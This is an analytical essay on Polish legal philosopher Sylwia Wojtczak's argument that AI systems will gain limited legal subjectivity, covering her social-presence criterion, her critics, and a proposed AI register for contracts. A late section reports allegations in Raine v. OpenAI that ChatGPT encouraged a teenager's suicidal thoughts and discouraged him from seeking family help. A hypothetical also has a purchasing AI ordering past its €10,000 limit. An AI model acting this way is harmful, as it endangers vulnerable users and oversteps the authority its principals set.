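# Sylwia Wojtczak on legal subjectivity for artificial intelligence

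## Who Sylwia Wojtczak is and the legal concepts she uses

Sylwia Wojtczak is a Polish legal philosopher and full professor at the University of Łódź. She argues that lawmakers should, and eventually will, give some artificial intelligence systems legal subjectivity, which is the status of holding rights, duties or legal powers. She thinks a lawmaker could grant a system only the few rights or duties that are useful and safe, and she does not want machines to have everything a human being has in law. She focuses on private law (called civil law in continental Europe), which covers contracts, property and compensation for damage.

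Wojtczak makes her case mainly in two texts. *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity* (Wojtczak, 2021) sets out the theory in nine journal pages. *Toward a Conceptual Network for the Private Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Księżak and Wojtczak, 2023) applies it to contract, property, copyright and liability at book length. The book's chapter on legal subjectivity repeats much of the article word for word, so where the two agree about personhood, they should be read as a single argument. Paweł Księżak, her co-author, is a civil lawyer at the same university and was a judge of Poland's Supreme Court when they wrote the book.

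### From metaphor to machines

Sylwia Wojtczak heads the Department of Law Policy at the University of Łódź. Her wider research deals with the values behind legal rules, the language of the law and how lawyers come to know things. In *The Metaphorical Engine of Legal Reasoning and Legal Interpretation*, Wojtczak (2017) took the thesis from cognitive linguistics that metaphor is a key element of human thought and looked for its effects in legal texts. She also directed a project on metaphor in Polish legal language, with money from the National Science Centre, a Polish public research funder.

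The same funder later paid for the work on AI, with Księżak as principal investigator. In their project summary, the National Science Centre's *Civil law and artificial intelligence*, the applicants proposed to find out whether civil law could absorb AI or was on the threshold of a revolution, though they were already "convinced" that it needed "urgent, very deep changes on many levels". They asked, among other things, whether it is enough to attribute whatever an AI does to the person using it, or whether AI's growing autonomy would force lawmakers to give it some form of subjectivity. They planned to use cognitive linguistics as well as the usual legal methods of analysing provisions and comparing legal systems. They ruled out sociological methods because their models would be basic and some distance from practice. This is odd, given that Wojtczak later made presence in social life the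 test of who counts as a legal subject.

Her publications on AI from these years include:

- 2020: Księżak and Wojtczak (2020), in *Prawa Asimova, czyli science fiction jako fundament nowego prawa cywilnego*, criticised the European Parliament for listing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics among the foundations of a future civil law on robots.
- 2020: a second paper with Księżak, *AI versus robot*, looked for the proper domain of a new European civil law. Księżak and Wojtczak cite it in the book for their conclusion that future legislation should deal with AI and not with robots.
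- 2021: Wojtczak's article on legal subjectivity went online in February and into print the next year.
- 2021: Wojtczak and Księżak, in *Causation in Civil Law and the Problems of Transparency in AI*, an article in the European Review of Private Law (2021), dealt with the difficulty of proving what caused a loss when nobody can see how an AI reached its output.
- 2023: the book with Księżak.

The article on subjectivity and the book acknowledge the grant. The other three papers have the same two authors and fall within the project's subject.

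In the Asimov paper, Księżak and Wojtczak ask whether a robot that may not "harm" a human being must avoid causing bodily injury, loss of property or hurt feelings. They also ask why it should obey anyone who happens to give it an order. They suspect that the Parliament was still picturing robots as androids, a decades-old image that popular culture keeps alive. Wojtczak makes similar complaints about how old images influence new law in most of her writing.

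Księżak and Wojtczak limit their book to narrow AI, though possibly stronger than the systems of their day. They leave out superintelligence because they think nobody can predict its consequences. As a rule, they also reject the objection "this is not possible", since technology moves too fast for a cautious book to last. General-purpose models have since blurred the line between narrow and general AI, which somewhat vindicates their rejection of that objection. It also makes the book's restriction to narrow AI harder to apply and more important than when the book came out.

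Wojtczak also joined the University of Łódź's *AI Work Team*, which began a two-year term in January 2021 to study AI and labour law. In March 2021 she opened a team discussion on how AI forces changes in the "conceptual grid" of private law. A brief web search found nothing by her on AI after the 2023 book, but it could easily have missed something.

### Owning a house without being able to sell it

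Suppose a grandmother dies and leaves her house to a six-month-old girl. The baby owns the house. If a neighbour wrecks the fence, the neighbour owes compensation to the baby, not her parents. But the baby cannot sell the house herself, so an adult has to do it for her.

Lawyers describe her position with two concepts. She has legal capacity, which is the ability to hold rights and duties, whether or not one can act for oneself. But she lacks capacity for juridical acts, which is the ability to change legal relations by one's own act, such as by concluding a contract. Wojtczak uses slightly different English names for these concepts, and holds that legal subjectivity in any actual legal system depends on both.

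Księżak and Wojtczak sort legally relevant facts by the part human will plays in them. A juridical act is one that a person performs in order to bring about legal consequences, which follow because the person intended them. Signing a contract is an example. Picking up a lost wallet is not, because the person does it deliberately and acquires some duties, but doesn't do it in order to acquire them. Nor is a birth or a death, which changes legal relations whatever anyone wants.

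Because intent matters so much, legal systems withhold this capacity from people who lack the judgement to use it, chiefly young children and adults whom a court has fully incapacitated. To protect them, civil law countries usually treat a contract they sign as void. In Germany, for example, a child under seven cannot make a contract at all. An ordinary adult can also lose the capacity temporarily. Under the Polish Civil Code, a declaration has no force if the person making it was unable to decide freely or consciously, which can happen because of drink or drugs. A juristic person (an entity other than a human being, such as a company or foundation, that the law treats as a person) can perform juridical acts within the limits of legislation and its own founding documents, but it cannot make a will because it cannot die.

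Wojtczak uses the example of the infant to separate two questions that people tend to confuse, whether an AI could own something and whether it could sign a contract. Even if an AI could not sign a contract, it might still be able to own something.

The example of the infant shows that an entity can coherently hold rights without being able to exercise them, but it does not show that a machine should have any. Księżak and Wojtczak themselves write that lawmakers treat children and mentally disabled adults with such care because of their human dignity, and that AI gives no reason for the same care.

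### Four kinds of subject in Polish law

People who argue about AI personhood often talk as if the law contained persons and things and nothing in between. Wojtczak finds four kinds of legal subject in Poland alone:

- Natural persons, which means human beings.
- Juristic persons: the State Treasury, and organisations to which specific provisions give legal personality.
- "Defective" juristic persons: organisations that have legal capacity by statute although they are not legal persons. Registered partnerships are the textbook case.
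- Other entities, which are not persons of any type but have some rights, duties or powers. Her example is animals. Under a 1997 act they are living beings that can feel pain, neither things nor persons, and they are entitled to respect, protection and care.

The defective juristic person is hard to reconcile with a yes-or-no view of personhood. A Polish registered partnership can own land, take on debts and sue people, but Polish legislators have not given it the title of legal person. They created this intermediate status because businesses needed it.

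Animals are weaker support. A statute that entitles a dog to care may give the dog a right, or it may only impose duties on people concerning the dog, just as conservation rules impose duties concerning old buildings without giving the buildings rights. Wojtczak includes animals on the list without arguing the point in detail. Without them, three kinds remain, all of them either human beings or organisations that human beings set up.

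### The bundle theory, and how much of it she accepts

The theory that best fits such a list is the 2019 bundle theory of Visa Kurki, a Finnish legal philosopher. Kurki describes legal personhood as a cluster of separate but connected elements, mainly particular types of claim-rights, responsibilities and competences. A claim-right is a right to something that somebody else has a duty to provide. A competence is a power to change legal relations, such as an owner's power to sell. Kurki took this vocabulary from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century who distinguished the several meanings of the loosely used word "right".

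A baby who owns a house and a company are both persons in law, though neither has the full set of claim-rights, responsibilities and competences. The baby has an owner's claim-rights but few responsibilities and almost no competences of her own. The company has many of all three but cannot marry.

Wojtczak calls legal subjectivity "gradable, discrete, discontinuous, multifaceted, and fluid", meaning that an entity can have more or less of it and that it comes in separate pieces, which lawmakers can add or take away. Human rights are the exception because, on the prevailing view, no lawmaker may remove them.

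Wojtczak accepts the "general spirit" of Kurki's theory but not all the details, and she never lists the ones she rejects. One may be the word "particular". If personhood requires particular types of rights, an entity could presumably hold a right or two without being a person. Wojtczak sets no such minimum, and she treats legal subjectivity and legal personhood as the same concept. (Księżak, writing alone in 2020, kept the two apart.) A single narrow right, such as the right to be named as the author of a picture, would therefore make an AI a legal subject in her sense. Critics alarmed by the phrase "AI personhood" may find this reassuring, or they may find it somewhat evasive.

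### Ascribing a status

Wojtczak draws on a 1949 essay by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to explain what makes an entity a legal subject. Hart argued that when we call something a person's action, we ascribe responsibility under accepted social rules rather than describe it. The ascription is defeasible, meaning that exceptions can defeat it. Wojtczak replaces "action" with "legal subjectivity" in Hart's sentence. In her view, a lawmaker or judge who calls something a legal subject confers a status on it rather than describing it.

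Wojtczak borrows the example of a judge saying "guilty" from the philosopher Vitaly Ogleznev. The word changes the defendant's legal position and commits other people to treating the defendant accordingly. It has this effect only because a judge says it under conventions that people already accept, so the same word shouted from the public gallery would not have it.

If this is right, the question is whether lawmakers have good reason to confer legal subjectivity on AI. An engineer would not find it by taking an AI system apart, just as an auditor would not find it in a company's filing cabinets.

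Hart's essay is weak support, though. He left it out of his 1968 collection *Punishment and Responsibility* because he no longer thought its main claims were defensible. Peter Geach, another British philosopher, had pointed out that people also use supposedly ascriptive words in sentences that ascribe nothing. "If this firm is a legal person, it can sue" doesn't confer a status on anyone. A student who writes in an exam that Polish companies are legal persons is correctly describing Polish law.

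Wojtczak needs only the weaker claim, that the status exists because somebody with authority conferred it. Few lawyers would dispute this for companies, but it is much more contentious for human beings, because many people think the law recognises human personhood and does not create it. Wojtczak partly agrees. She writes that the law may *recognise* subjectivity in some entities and *assign* it to others, and she places human rights outside the lawmaker's power. The ascriptive account is therefore strongest for the artificial entities she cares about.

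She also warns against mixing up three perspectives on subjectivity: that of philosophy, that of law in general, and that of the law in force at a certain place and time. She thinks these concern different objects, so a philosopher who asks whether a machine has moral standing and a Polish lawyer who asks whether it can be a party to a contract are working on different problems. In the book, Księżak and Wojtczak go further and disclaim any interest in who deserves legal subjectivity. They want only to describe who in fact has it and to infer from that what may happen with AI. They don't keep to this, since one section of the chapter is headed "Should AI Be Endowed with Legal Subjectivity?"

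### Old words and new concepts

The book's method draws heavily on her work on metaphor. Wojtczak and Witczak-Plisiecka (2019), in *Metaphors and Legal Language*, examined a Polish act of 2002 that made organisations liable for crimes. Polish lawyers had long held that only a human being can be guilty, but European Union law now required them to allow for corporate liability. Neither the drafters nor Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had to say what a juristic person is. The drafters mixed several images. In some articles of the act the juristic person is much like a human being, with a reputation to lose and the ability to improve morally. In others it is a man-made object, a collection of people, or property. The Tribunal then held that the liability was repressive but not criminal in the strict sense, only "secondary and derivative".

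Sometimes the traditional image of a concept makes it harder to apply to new cases. Theft is traditionally pictured as somebody carrying off an object, which fits badly when the "thief" copies a file and the owner still has it. In another Polish case, the accused had used blank white plastic cards to steal money, and argued that the cards could not be forgeries because they looked so little like bank cards. The appeal court rejected the argument because the most important feature of a bank card was its function, which the white cards performed.

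Księżak and Wojtczak build their method on a distinction between a term, which is a label, and a concept, which is the set of beliefs and postulates that people hold about the thing with that label. When something new turns up, lawmakers can introduce a new term or stretch an old one. Polish lawmakers did the first when they added the English word "leasing" to the Civil Code next to *najem*, the traditional rental agreement. They did the second in the Criminal Code of 1997, which extended the offence of handling stolen goods to software. The 1969 code had covered only tangible things. Both methods cause problems. New terms can multiply until ordinary people cannot follow the law, and stretched terms invite equivocation, where people use one word for two concepts and misunderstand each other. Księżak and Wojtczak consider the dispute over legal personality for AI one of the best examples of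 equivocation. One side hears "person" and thinks of a human being, while the other thinks of a limited company.

Their remedy is to change the concepts openly. They cite the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's observation that textbooks written after a scientific revolution tend to hide that there was one. They want jurists to avoid doing the same with AI by quietly giving new ideas old names for the sake of continuity. This is a fair demand, but they meet it only in part, because their own chapters keep old terms like "Consent", "Property" and "Contract" as titles while openly broadening their meanings. Whether that prevents equivocation depends on how clearly each chapter says what it has changed.

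The Polish theorist Piszko (2024), in *Krytyczna analiza tezy o przydatnosci idei*, criticised two books on legal metaphor that Wojtczak wrote or co-wrote in 2017, along with the expectation that cognitive methods should replace the traditional ways of interpreting statutes. Wojtczak's argument about AI depends on a much weaker claim. A lawyer can keep every traditional rule of interpretation and still agree that "person" means one thing for a newborn and another for the State Treasury.

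## Why social presence, not sentience or reason, makes a legal subject

People who ask whether a machine could be a legal subject usually start with the inside of the machine. Can it feel? Can it reason? Wojtczak thinks they are looking in the wrong place. In her 2021 article she argues that an entity becomes a legal subject because it has some role in the network of social relations, even a passive one, and because people value it there. Her argument has four steps:

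1. Lawyers who compare AI with animals or companies assume a single ladder of beings, which ranks them by their likeness to humans and gives each a legal status to match.
2. The ladder measures sentience (the ability to feel) and reason. Neither is necessary or sufficient for legal subjectivity, and nobody can observe them in anyone else.
3. Law is a social enterprise, so the true criterion is presence in social life, together with social value.
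4. AI has both, or soon will. Lawmakers will therefore end up giving it some kind of legal subjectivity.

### One ladder for every being

On the ladder Wojtczak describes, animals are at the bottom because they feel but do not reason. Current AI comes next, with imperfect reason and no feeling. Companies rank higher because they have the combined reason of the people in them, though they feel nothing. Humans are at the top. An AI that reasoned perfectly and acquired some feeling would rank above companies and equal to humans.

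She sees this picture in copyright law. A macaque called Naruto accidentally photographed himself, and in 2018 a US appeals court threw out a copyright claim in his name. Some lawyers infer that an AI cannot be an author either. That follows only if AI and monkeys belong on the same scale, and Wojtczak denies that they do. She treats animals as a separate category rather than as poor copies of humans, whereas the founders of AI set out to imitate humans at their best.

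This answer is awkward for her because she uses likeness to humans to separate AI from monkeys, after rejecting it as a way to rank beings.

### What sentience and reason fail to explain

Her strongest claim is that a legal subject needs neither sentience nor reason. A newborn reasons very little and a person in a deep coma may feel nothing, yet both are legal subjects, as are companies. Chesterman (2026), who opposes AI personhood, reports a version of this point in *From Slaves to Synths?*. US courts refused to recognise two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, as persons, reasoning that rights presuppose duties. Critics replied that infants and comatose patients have no duties either.

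Her other counterexamples vary in strength. She points out that a three-day-old embryo in a woman's body and an embryo in a laboratory dish can differ in legal status. Neither feels nor thinks, so something else must explain the difference. She also cites the Whanganui River, which is a legal subject in New Zealand. But as she says in a footnote, Māori culture regards certain rivers as sentient and rational. Within that culture, the river is not a counterexample to the view that legal subjects must be sentient or rational.

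She says less against the idea that sentience and reason are *sufficient*. If they were, she writes, we would be "doomed to forever seeking a border" between enough of them and too little. This shows that the line is hard to draw, but lawmakers often draw rough lines, such as setting adulthood at eighteen.

Her point about observation also proves less than she wants. Nobody can directly observe another person's experience, but judges routinely infer from behaviour, without demanding certainty, whether somebody intended to kill or was too drunk to sign a contract. The point is stronger against machines that learned to talk from human writing, because they could produce the outward signs of feeling without feeling anything.

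One can accept all of this and still reject Wojtczak's criterion. Novelli (2022), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, agrees that conscience, empathy and feeling may be neither necessary nor sufficient for personhood. But Novelli treats personhood as an instrument that lawmakers should use where it distributes the risks and costs of AI better than the alternatives. Wojtczak therefore needs an independent argument for preferring social presence to this criterion.

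### The brother in a coma

Wojtczak starts from an example by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man's right hand can put money into his left hand. The right can even write a deed of gift, and the left a receipt. But this isn't a gift, because nothing follows from it in practice. Wojtczak thinks that law, like a gift, needs other people, and she concludes that participation in social life, "whatever the role", is the true criterion of subjectivity.

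Social presence cannot be enough, because money is thoroughly social and nobody considers a banknote a legal subject. Wojtczak tries to exclude such things with the example of a great painting, which she says has intrinsic value but does not influence the character of social relationships. Yet a painting can affect relationships, as when heirs fight over who owns it. She seems to mean that people have relationships with each other over a painting, not with the painting itself. That distinction is sensible, but it assumes that we can already tell a participant from an object.

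A participant in the social network doesn't have to do anything. Wojtczak imagines that her brother is in a coma. His wife would obviously still be his wife and Wojtczak's sister-in-law. She would be neither if people treated him as missing from the network, so he must still be in it.

Wojtczak uses an early miscarriage as her example of a being that lacks social presence. Shortly before the miscarriage, the embryo does not differ physically from one that will go on developing. Yet she claims that not even the most zealous pro-life activist would try to make the miscarried embryo a legal subject, because it is nobody's sibling, neighbour or ward. A baby born alive but permanently unconscious would have a place in social life. She explains the Roman rule on unborn children in the same way. The rule treats them as already born where this benefits them, for instance so that they can inherit,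 on condition that they later join social life.

Some parents name and mourn an embryo lost at ten weeks. Wojtczak sets such cases aside as "very private or idiosyncratic" attitudes. Somebody has to decide when an attitude is common enough to count as social, and she doesn't say who.

Dead relatives are a harder case for Wojtczak's test. A dead grandmother is still somebody's grandmother, and her family may value her more than most living people. Under Polish family law, the tie between in-laws outlasts the marriage that created it, so if the brother in the coma died, his widow would still be Wojtczak's sister-in-law. The test gives the same result for a dead brother as for a comatose one, even though a human being's legal capacity ends at death.

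She could treat presence and value as necessary conditions only, which fits her statement that an entity is a subject "only when" it has them, but then AI's presence would not guarantee that it is a legal subject. Alternatively, she could accept that the dead are legal subjects to a small degree. Some lawyers do speak of a narrow subjectivity after death, to support the rules on organ donation and the use of corpses in teaching. This suits her view that subjectivity comes in separate pieces, but it makes legal subjects so common that adding AI would mean little.

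### The car and the chatbot

Wojtczak does not treat autonomy as decisive, though much of the debate about AI personhood does. Even the most autonomous car, she writes, is only a means of travel unless it has some special functions. A chatbot under human supervision is less autonomous, but it may lead someone to sign a contract, sway a court's verdict, or influence whether a person commits suicide. Something that talks to people in their own language, and can change their decisions and even their personality, has something closer to a role than to the function of a calculator that adds up a shopping bill.

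Wojtczak is right that autonomy matters less than people think. A robot that wandered the seabed alone for fifty years would be highly autonomous but would deal with no one. But influence is a poor test of a role, because advertisements and slot machines also influence people's decisions. The chatbot differs from them mainly because it replies. If that difference is what matters, her test depends largely on an ability of the machine, which is the kind of criterion she wanted to avoid.

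Wojtczak's evidence that people accept AI in a social role comes from robots that keep old people company or help autistic children. An adult who treats a teddy bear as alive may be referred to a psychiatrist. People don't react this way to a pensioner who grows attached to a care robot, and many consider the robot useful because of the attachment.

### Does usefulness make legal subjectivity "inescapable"?

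When people value a participant in social life for its own sake, Wojtczak expects them to treat it as a legal subject to some extent. She thinks pets are moving this way, since many owners regret that they cannot give them a status like a family member's in a divorce or a will. When people value a participant only for its use, in her view, whether society should give it any legal subjectivity depends on "the measure and the quality of that value."

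Wojtczak says that current AI has value only as a useful thing. It might gain intrinsic value in the distant future, if it begins to feel or "successfully imitates" feeling. So for now her argument depends on a judgement about usefulness. Because that judgement could go either way, it does not support a word like "inescapable".

Wojtczak's argument also needs AI to be more useful as a legal subject than as a thing, and her examples of care robots don't show this. A company would be nearly worthless if it could not own property and make contracts in its own name, because that is most of what a company is for. But a chatbot can help with homework or comfort a pensioner while remaining somebody's property.

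Her example of Roman slaves weakens her argument further. She writes that Romans valued citizens for themselves and slaves for their use, and that both were legal subjects, though slaves in a narrower scope. But Chesterman writes that only the free male citizen was a legal subject and that slaves were property. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, find two Roman usages, a broad one in which every human being was a *persona* and a narrower one that excluded enslaved people as sellable things. On any of these accounts, Rome gave very little legal standing to people who were present in its households and whose labour it depended on, a terrible injustice that lasted for centuries. Being present and useful evidently doesn't force a society to grant people much legal standing.

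Read loosely, Wojtczak's forecast is almost certainly right, because she predicts only "some kind of subjectivity", with no minimum and no date. Księżak and Wojtczak (2023) repeat it in similar terms in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity*, a chapter of their book. One narrow right in one country would fulfil the forecast. Arguably this had happened before she wrote, since Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia in 2017, a gesture that Novelli and colleagues describe as largely symbolic. The forecast is of little use to a lawmaker because a symbolic gesture could fulfil it.

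### From what is to what should be

In a footnote, Wojtczak responds to the charge that she derives norms from facts. She first argues that nobody can create the relevant social facts at will. A government cannot simply erase an unwanted group from social life, because bonds within the group survive, and nobody in Poland or Italy could turn a stone or a doll into a participant. She also says that she does not base statements about duties on these facts. Elsewhere in the article, she explains that she means "should" in a "prospective rather than prescriptive sense", so she is predicting how people will treat an entity rather than telling them how to treat it.

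This works as long as she sticks to predicting. But she sets out to answer whether AI *should* have legal subjectivity, and she ends by urging legal scholars to prepare proposals. Although a prediction can show that it would be prudent to prepare for a change, it can't show that the change would be good.

The footnote is also hard to reconcile with her view that lawmakers and judges confer the status. Palka (2025) concludes more simply that legal subjectivity for AI is only a matter of legislative decision. Companies seem to support Palka, because a company registered this morning, with no staff, customers or business, is already a legal subject, whereas Wojtczak insists that social presence comes first. She could plausibly reply that companies as a type mattered in social life before lawmakers gave them legal personality. But her criterion would then explain why lawmakers create a category,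 not which entities belong in it. For AI, a lawmaker would still have to decide whether the subject is the model, one user's copy of it or a single conversation.

### Critics, most of whom do not name her

Novelli and colleagues name Wojtczak once, in a list of moderate authors who think decisions about AI personhood should depend on broad social and political considerations. They don't discuss her argument. The other critics below don't name her, but they attack ideas she relies on.

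Chesterman warns against the "android fallacy", a term from Neil Richards and William Smart for the temptation to see moral agency in any system that behaves socially. People readily attribute emotions to machines with eyes, voices or names, and he argues that legal personality built on this "anthropomorphic projection" would rest on an illusion. He thinks that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now.

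Wojtczak can partly answer the objection, because her criterion doesn't require anyone to believe that a machine feels, and nobody thinks that a company feels. But the objection damages her account of intrinsic value, since she says that a successful imitation of feeling might be enough for people to value an AI for itself. A false belief could then help to produce a legal status. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) describes social robots as technologies deliberately designed for social presence. If so, manufacturers can produce much of the social fact that she says nobody can produce at will.

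Chesterman also rejects the comparison with companies, because a company is a group of humans and its decisions lead back to them. Wojtczak had already argued that the human element is not logically necessary. Some partnerships have only companies as partners, and one can imagine a foundation whose founding document only tells a bank to pay out a sum every year until the money runs out, although a human would still have written those instructions.

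A related dispute in ethics concerns "relationalism", the view that a robot's moral standing depends on how humans relate to it rather than on what it is. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Of the two, Coeckelbergh is closer to Wojtczak. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, quotes his view that the status of AIs will depend on how they are "embedded in our social life". Lima and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, report that he grounds this status in AIs' value to humans.

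Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, makes three objections to relationalism:

- It still puts humans at the centre, since only human reactions count.
- It smuggles properties back in, because how people relate to a thing depends on what the thing is like.
- It leads to absurd results. People grow attached to all sorts of objects, including a child's security blanket and the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*, so these might have moral standing too.

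Sætra is writing about moral standing, and Wojtczak separates legal from moral status, so not all of the objections apply to her. She can dismiss the objection about putting humans at the centre, because law is a human institution. The objection about properties applies to her fully, as her contrast between the car and the chatbot shows. To the volleyball example, she can reply that one person's attachment is not enough and that society has to accept the object. Sætra asks who would make such decisions. Wojtczak answers that it depends on the society, time and place, which may be adequate as a description of how societies differ but gives a judge little guidance.

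*"Legal personality" of artificial intelligence* (2023), by Kostenko, Bieliakov and colleagues, appeared in the same journal as Wojtczak's paper two years later and does not cite her. Like her, they hold that any legal subject must first have a place in the social system. But they think that a being acquires this place through socialisation, which forms its will and consciousness, and that a machine's "self-learning" is a different process. They conclude that nobody can create an AI capable of becoming a legal subject. Wojtczak's position is stronger, because a newborn is a legal subject without having gone through socialisation.

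Novelli and colleagues come closest to her view. They argue that, without legislation, courts are unlikely to recognise AI as a legal person unless AI systems first gain legitimacy in practice by exercising rights and filling social roles over a long period, as companies once did. This requires more than passive presence. They also cite Nadia Banteka's study of US case law, in which the most frequent condition for an artificial entity's personhood was a basis in statute (45%), compared with 15% for the ability to sue and be sued. Social presence is not among the leading conditions they report. They expect the policy debate on AI personhood in the European Union to stay largely inactive in the coming years.

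### How her forecast looks in 2026

Wojtczak predicted that AI would soon be present in social life, and it clearly now is. Chesterman, who does not argue for her position, writes that the boundaries between tool, agent and companion have blurred, and that companies market social robots to comfort the elderly, tutor children or serve as erotic soulmates. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) describe AI systems as more autonomous and unpredictable than ever, including agents that can plan and act with little or no human oversight.

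She also predicted that as AI became more present, people would notice and value it more, which would weaken an obstacle to legal subjectivity, the lack of social recognition. She claims firm support from a 2019 article by Dremliuga and colleagues. But in the passage she quotes, they call a lack of social recognition a crucial obstacle to legal personhood and expressly do not claim that recognition is necessary or enough for it.

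Gerdes and colleagues summarise a survey in which only a third of US participants were likely to support personhood and standing even for *sentient* AI. In another survey they describe, attitudes to robot rights depended largely on what people believed robots could think and feel. This is still a considerable obstacle for Wojtczak's theory, which treats legal subjectivity as a social fact, because the public seems to hold the view of sentience and reason that she calls a myth. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed. But Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) attacks personhood for chatbots as a project of technology investors, which suggests that familiarity can also increase hostility. The law has not changed much either. According to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), AI systems are not currently subjects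 of rights, and the law generally attributes their actions to their users or developers.

A US lawsuit closely resembles her example of the chatbot and the suicidal user. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT became the boy's closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied liability. The allegations are not findings, but in them the parents describe a chatbot that can change what people do with their lives, which is what Wojtczak meant by a role.

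The parents sued the chatbot's maker, though, not the chatbot. If the quality of AI's social value determines whether it deserves legal subjectivity, as Wojtczak says, evidence that chatbots harm their users also counts against granting it.

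## What a registered AI could do, own and claim

In their 2023 book, Księżak and Wojtczak build on the forecast that AI will get some legal subjectivity by proposing how it would work. A system would acquire legal capacity through an entry in a public register, and only for the purpose stated there. It could make contracts for its user, hold a little money and count as the author of a picture, but its owner could still delete it.

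They design this for the private law of continental Europe in general, which descends from Roman law, and not for any one country. They test their ideas mainly against the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules that European legal scholars published in 2009. They assume a liberal democracy and, as in the rest of the book, only narrow AI. Their favourite example is a refrigerator that studies its user's habits, health and social life and decides what food to order.

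### One machine, owned and owning

Księżak and Wojtczak use "punctual" subjectivity to mean a status that exists only at certain points, in those activities where the AI's social role justifies it. The refrigerator is a thing when its user sells it. When it orders milk in the user's name, it is a legal subject, to the extent that an agent needs to be one. If the law lets it hold a food budget, it is also an owner, even though somebody still owns it.

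This looks like a contradiction, because most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights, and objects, which don't. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022) has a good answer. It accepts that there is nothing in between, but adds that the same entity can be a subject in one legal relation and an object in another. For example, a company is a subject when it owns a factory and an object when its shareholders sell it.

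Księżak and Wojtczak also suggest dropping the word "person". In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but by 2020 the Parliament was insisting that AI systems have no legal personality. The authors think a neutral label, or no label at all, might calm people who object for ideological reasons. A neutral label makes sense because the word "person" confuses the debate. Having no label is harder to reconcile with their complaint about lawyers who hide new ideas to preserve an appearance of continuity.

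They write that full legal personality for AI would solve many problems but seems unnecessary and could even be dangerous. In the copyright chapter, they add that making AI a legal subject would not by itself settle whether it can be an author. Wojtczak never called for full personality in her 2021 article, so this hardly narrows its argument.

### From registration to a binding contract

The register does most of the work in the design:

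1. Every AI system goes into a register, ideally a single one for at least the European Union. Less significant systems could go into local or industry registers, but a system without any entry is illegal and has to leave the market.
2. The entry sets out the system's purpose, the scope of its activity, the technology behind it and its risks. It also puts the system in a class. Some classes have no capacity for juridical acts, such as making contracts, and others have a broad one.
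3. Capacity begins at the moment of registration and extends only as far as the entry.
4. In its dealings the AI identifies itself with a symbol. The other party can use this to look up the permitted scope, the validity of the certificate and the person liable for the system.
5. The other party can rely on the entry, much as a buyer of land relies on the land register.
6. Anything the AI does outside its entry is void, meaning that it has no legal effect.

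The comparison with land makes the scheme look a little safer than it is. Polish law generally protects an honest buyer of land even when the register is wrong. Księżak and Wojtczak would let people rebut the presumption that a registered AI has capacity, for example by proving that hacking, bad data or a serious error had impaired its decisions. The contract would then be void, even if the supplier had checked the register carefully.

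The scheme also depends on a system having a purpose that somebody can write down, as a refrigerator does. A general-purpose model can order stationery or draft a will, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance, so registration would have to attach to a particular deployment, such as one firm's purchasing agent with its own budget. Enforcement might still be easier than it sounds. The authorities would not have to find every unregistered system, because a supplier who knows that a contract with one would be void has a good reason to refuse the order.

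Under the model rules, a party's intention is whatever the other side could reasonably understand from its statements or conduct, so the refrigerator's order counts whether or not the machine has a mind. Księżak and Wojtczak treat the AI as the user's agent. They argue that an agent doesn't have to be a full legal person, because the user only needs somebody or something that can conclude the contract, and the seller expects the user to pay.

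Several consequences follow from treating it as an agent:

- The user must have capacity for juridical acts when authorising the AI, but not at each purchase. If the user later falls into a coma, the refrigerator's orders remain valid until a court or another competent body cancels the authorisation.
- The law attributes the AI's knowledge to the user. If the AI discovers that the goods belong to a third person, the user cannot plead ignorance.
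- If the AI exploits a seller's financial distress to get an excessively good price, the seller can escape from the contract, even if the user knew nothing about it.

People who deal with an AI would also get extra protection. The AI would have to disclose that it is not human, and the human party could have a period to withdraw without giving a reason. Księżak and Wojtczak would extend this right beyond consumers because an AI can out-calculate businesspeople too. The protection would be unnecessary when both parties are AIs.

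Under their sixth rule, on voidness, an AI registered to buy exotic wood could not make a binding purchase of bicycles. This departs sharply from company law. If a company registered to trade in exotic wood buys a shipment of bicycles, the purchase usually stands and the seller gets paid, though the directors may have to answer to the members for it.

English company law used to work similarly. Under the *ultra vires* doctrine, a contract outside a company's stated objects was void, and the House of Lords enforced this strictly in a railway case of 1875. Lawmakers later removed the rule's effect on outsiders because it let companies escape their contracts and left suppliers unpaid. Księżak and Wojtczak reply in part that a machine could check a digital register in a moment, whereas a Victorian merchant had to obtain the company's documents and guess what they covered. But even with quick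 access, a supplier would still have to guess whether a coffee machine, for example, counts as "office supplies".

### An order for €12,000

In an invented example, a law firm uses an AI whose register entry allows it to buy office supplies for up to €10,000. The AI orders desks and paper for €12,000.

Because the limit is in the register, the whole order is void, not just the €2,000 over the limit. The supplier cannot sue the firm for the price, and the firm cannot insist on delivery. If the desks have already arrived, the supplier can ask for them back under the ordinary rules on void contracts. If the firm still wants them, it can place a new order itself.

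The supplier may have lost money on transport. In a similar case, where a domestic refrigerator orders two tons of butter, Księżak and Wojtczak say that the AI's provider, not its user, should bear the damage unless the user knew about the act and agreed to it. Lawmakers could then keep the order void and make the firm pay compensation, or treat the AI as the firm's tool, so that the firm is bound by the order and owes €12,000.

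Suppose the register entry has no ceiling, but the firm itself told the AI to stay under €10,000. The AI then has the capacity to place the order but lacks the authority. The firm is not bound unless it ratifies the order, and the supplier can set a reasonable deadline for the firm to decide. If the firm refuses, the supplier can claim enough compensation to put it where it would have been if the AI had had authority, unless the supplier knew, or should have known, about the firm's limit.

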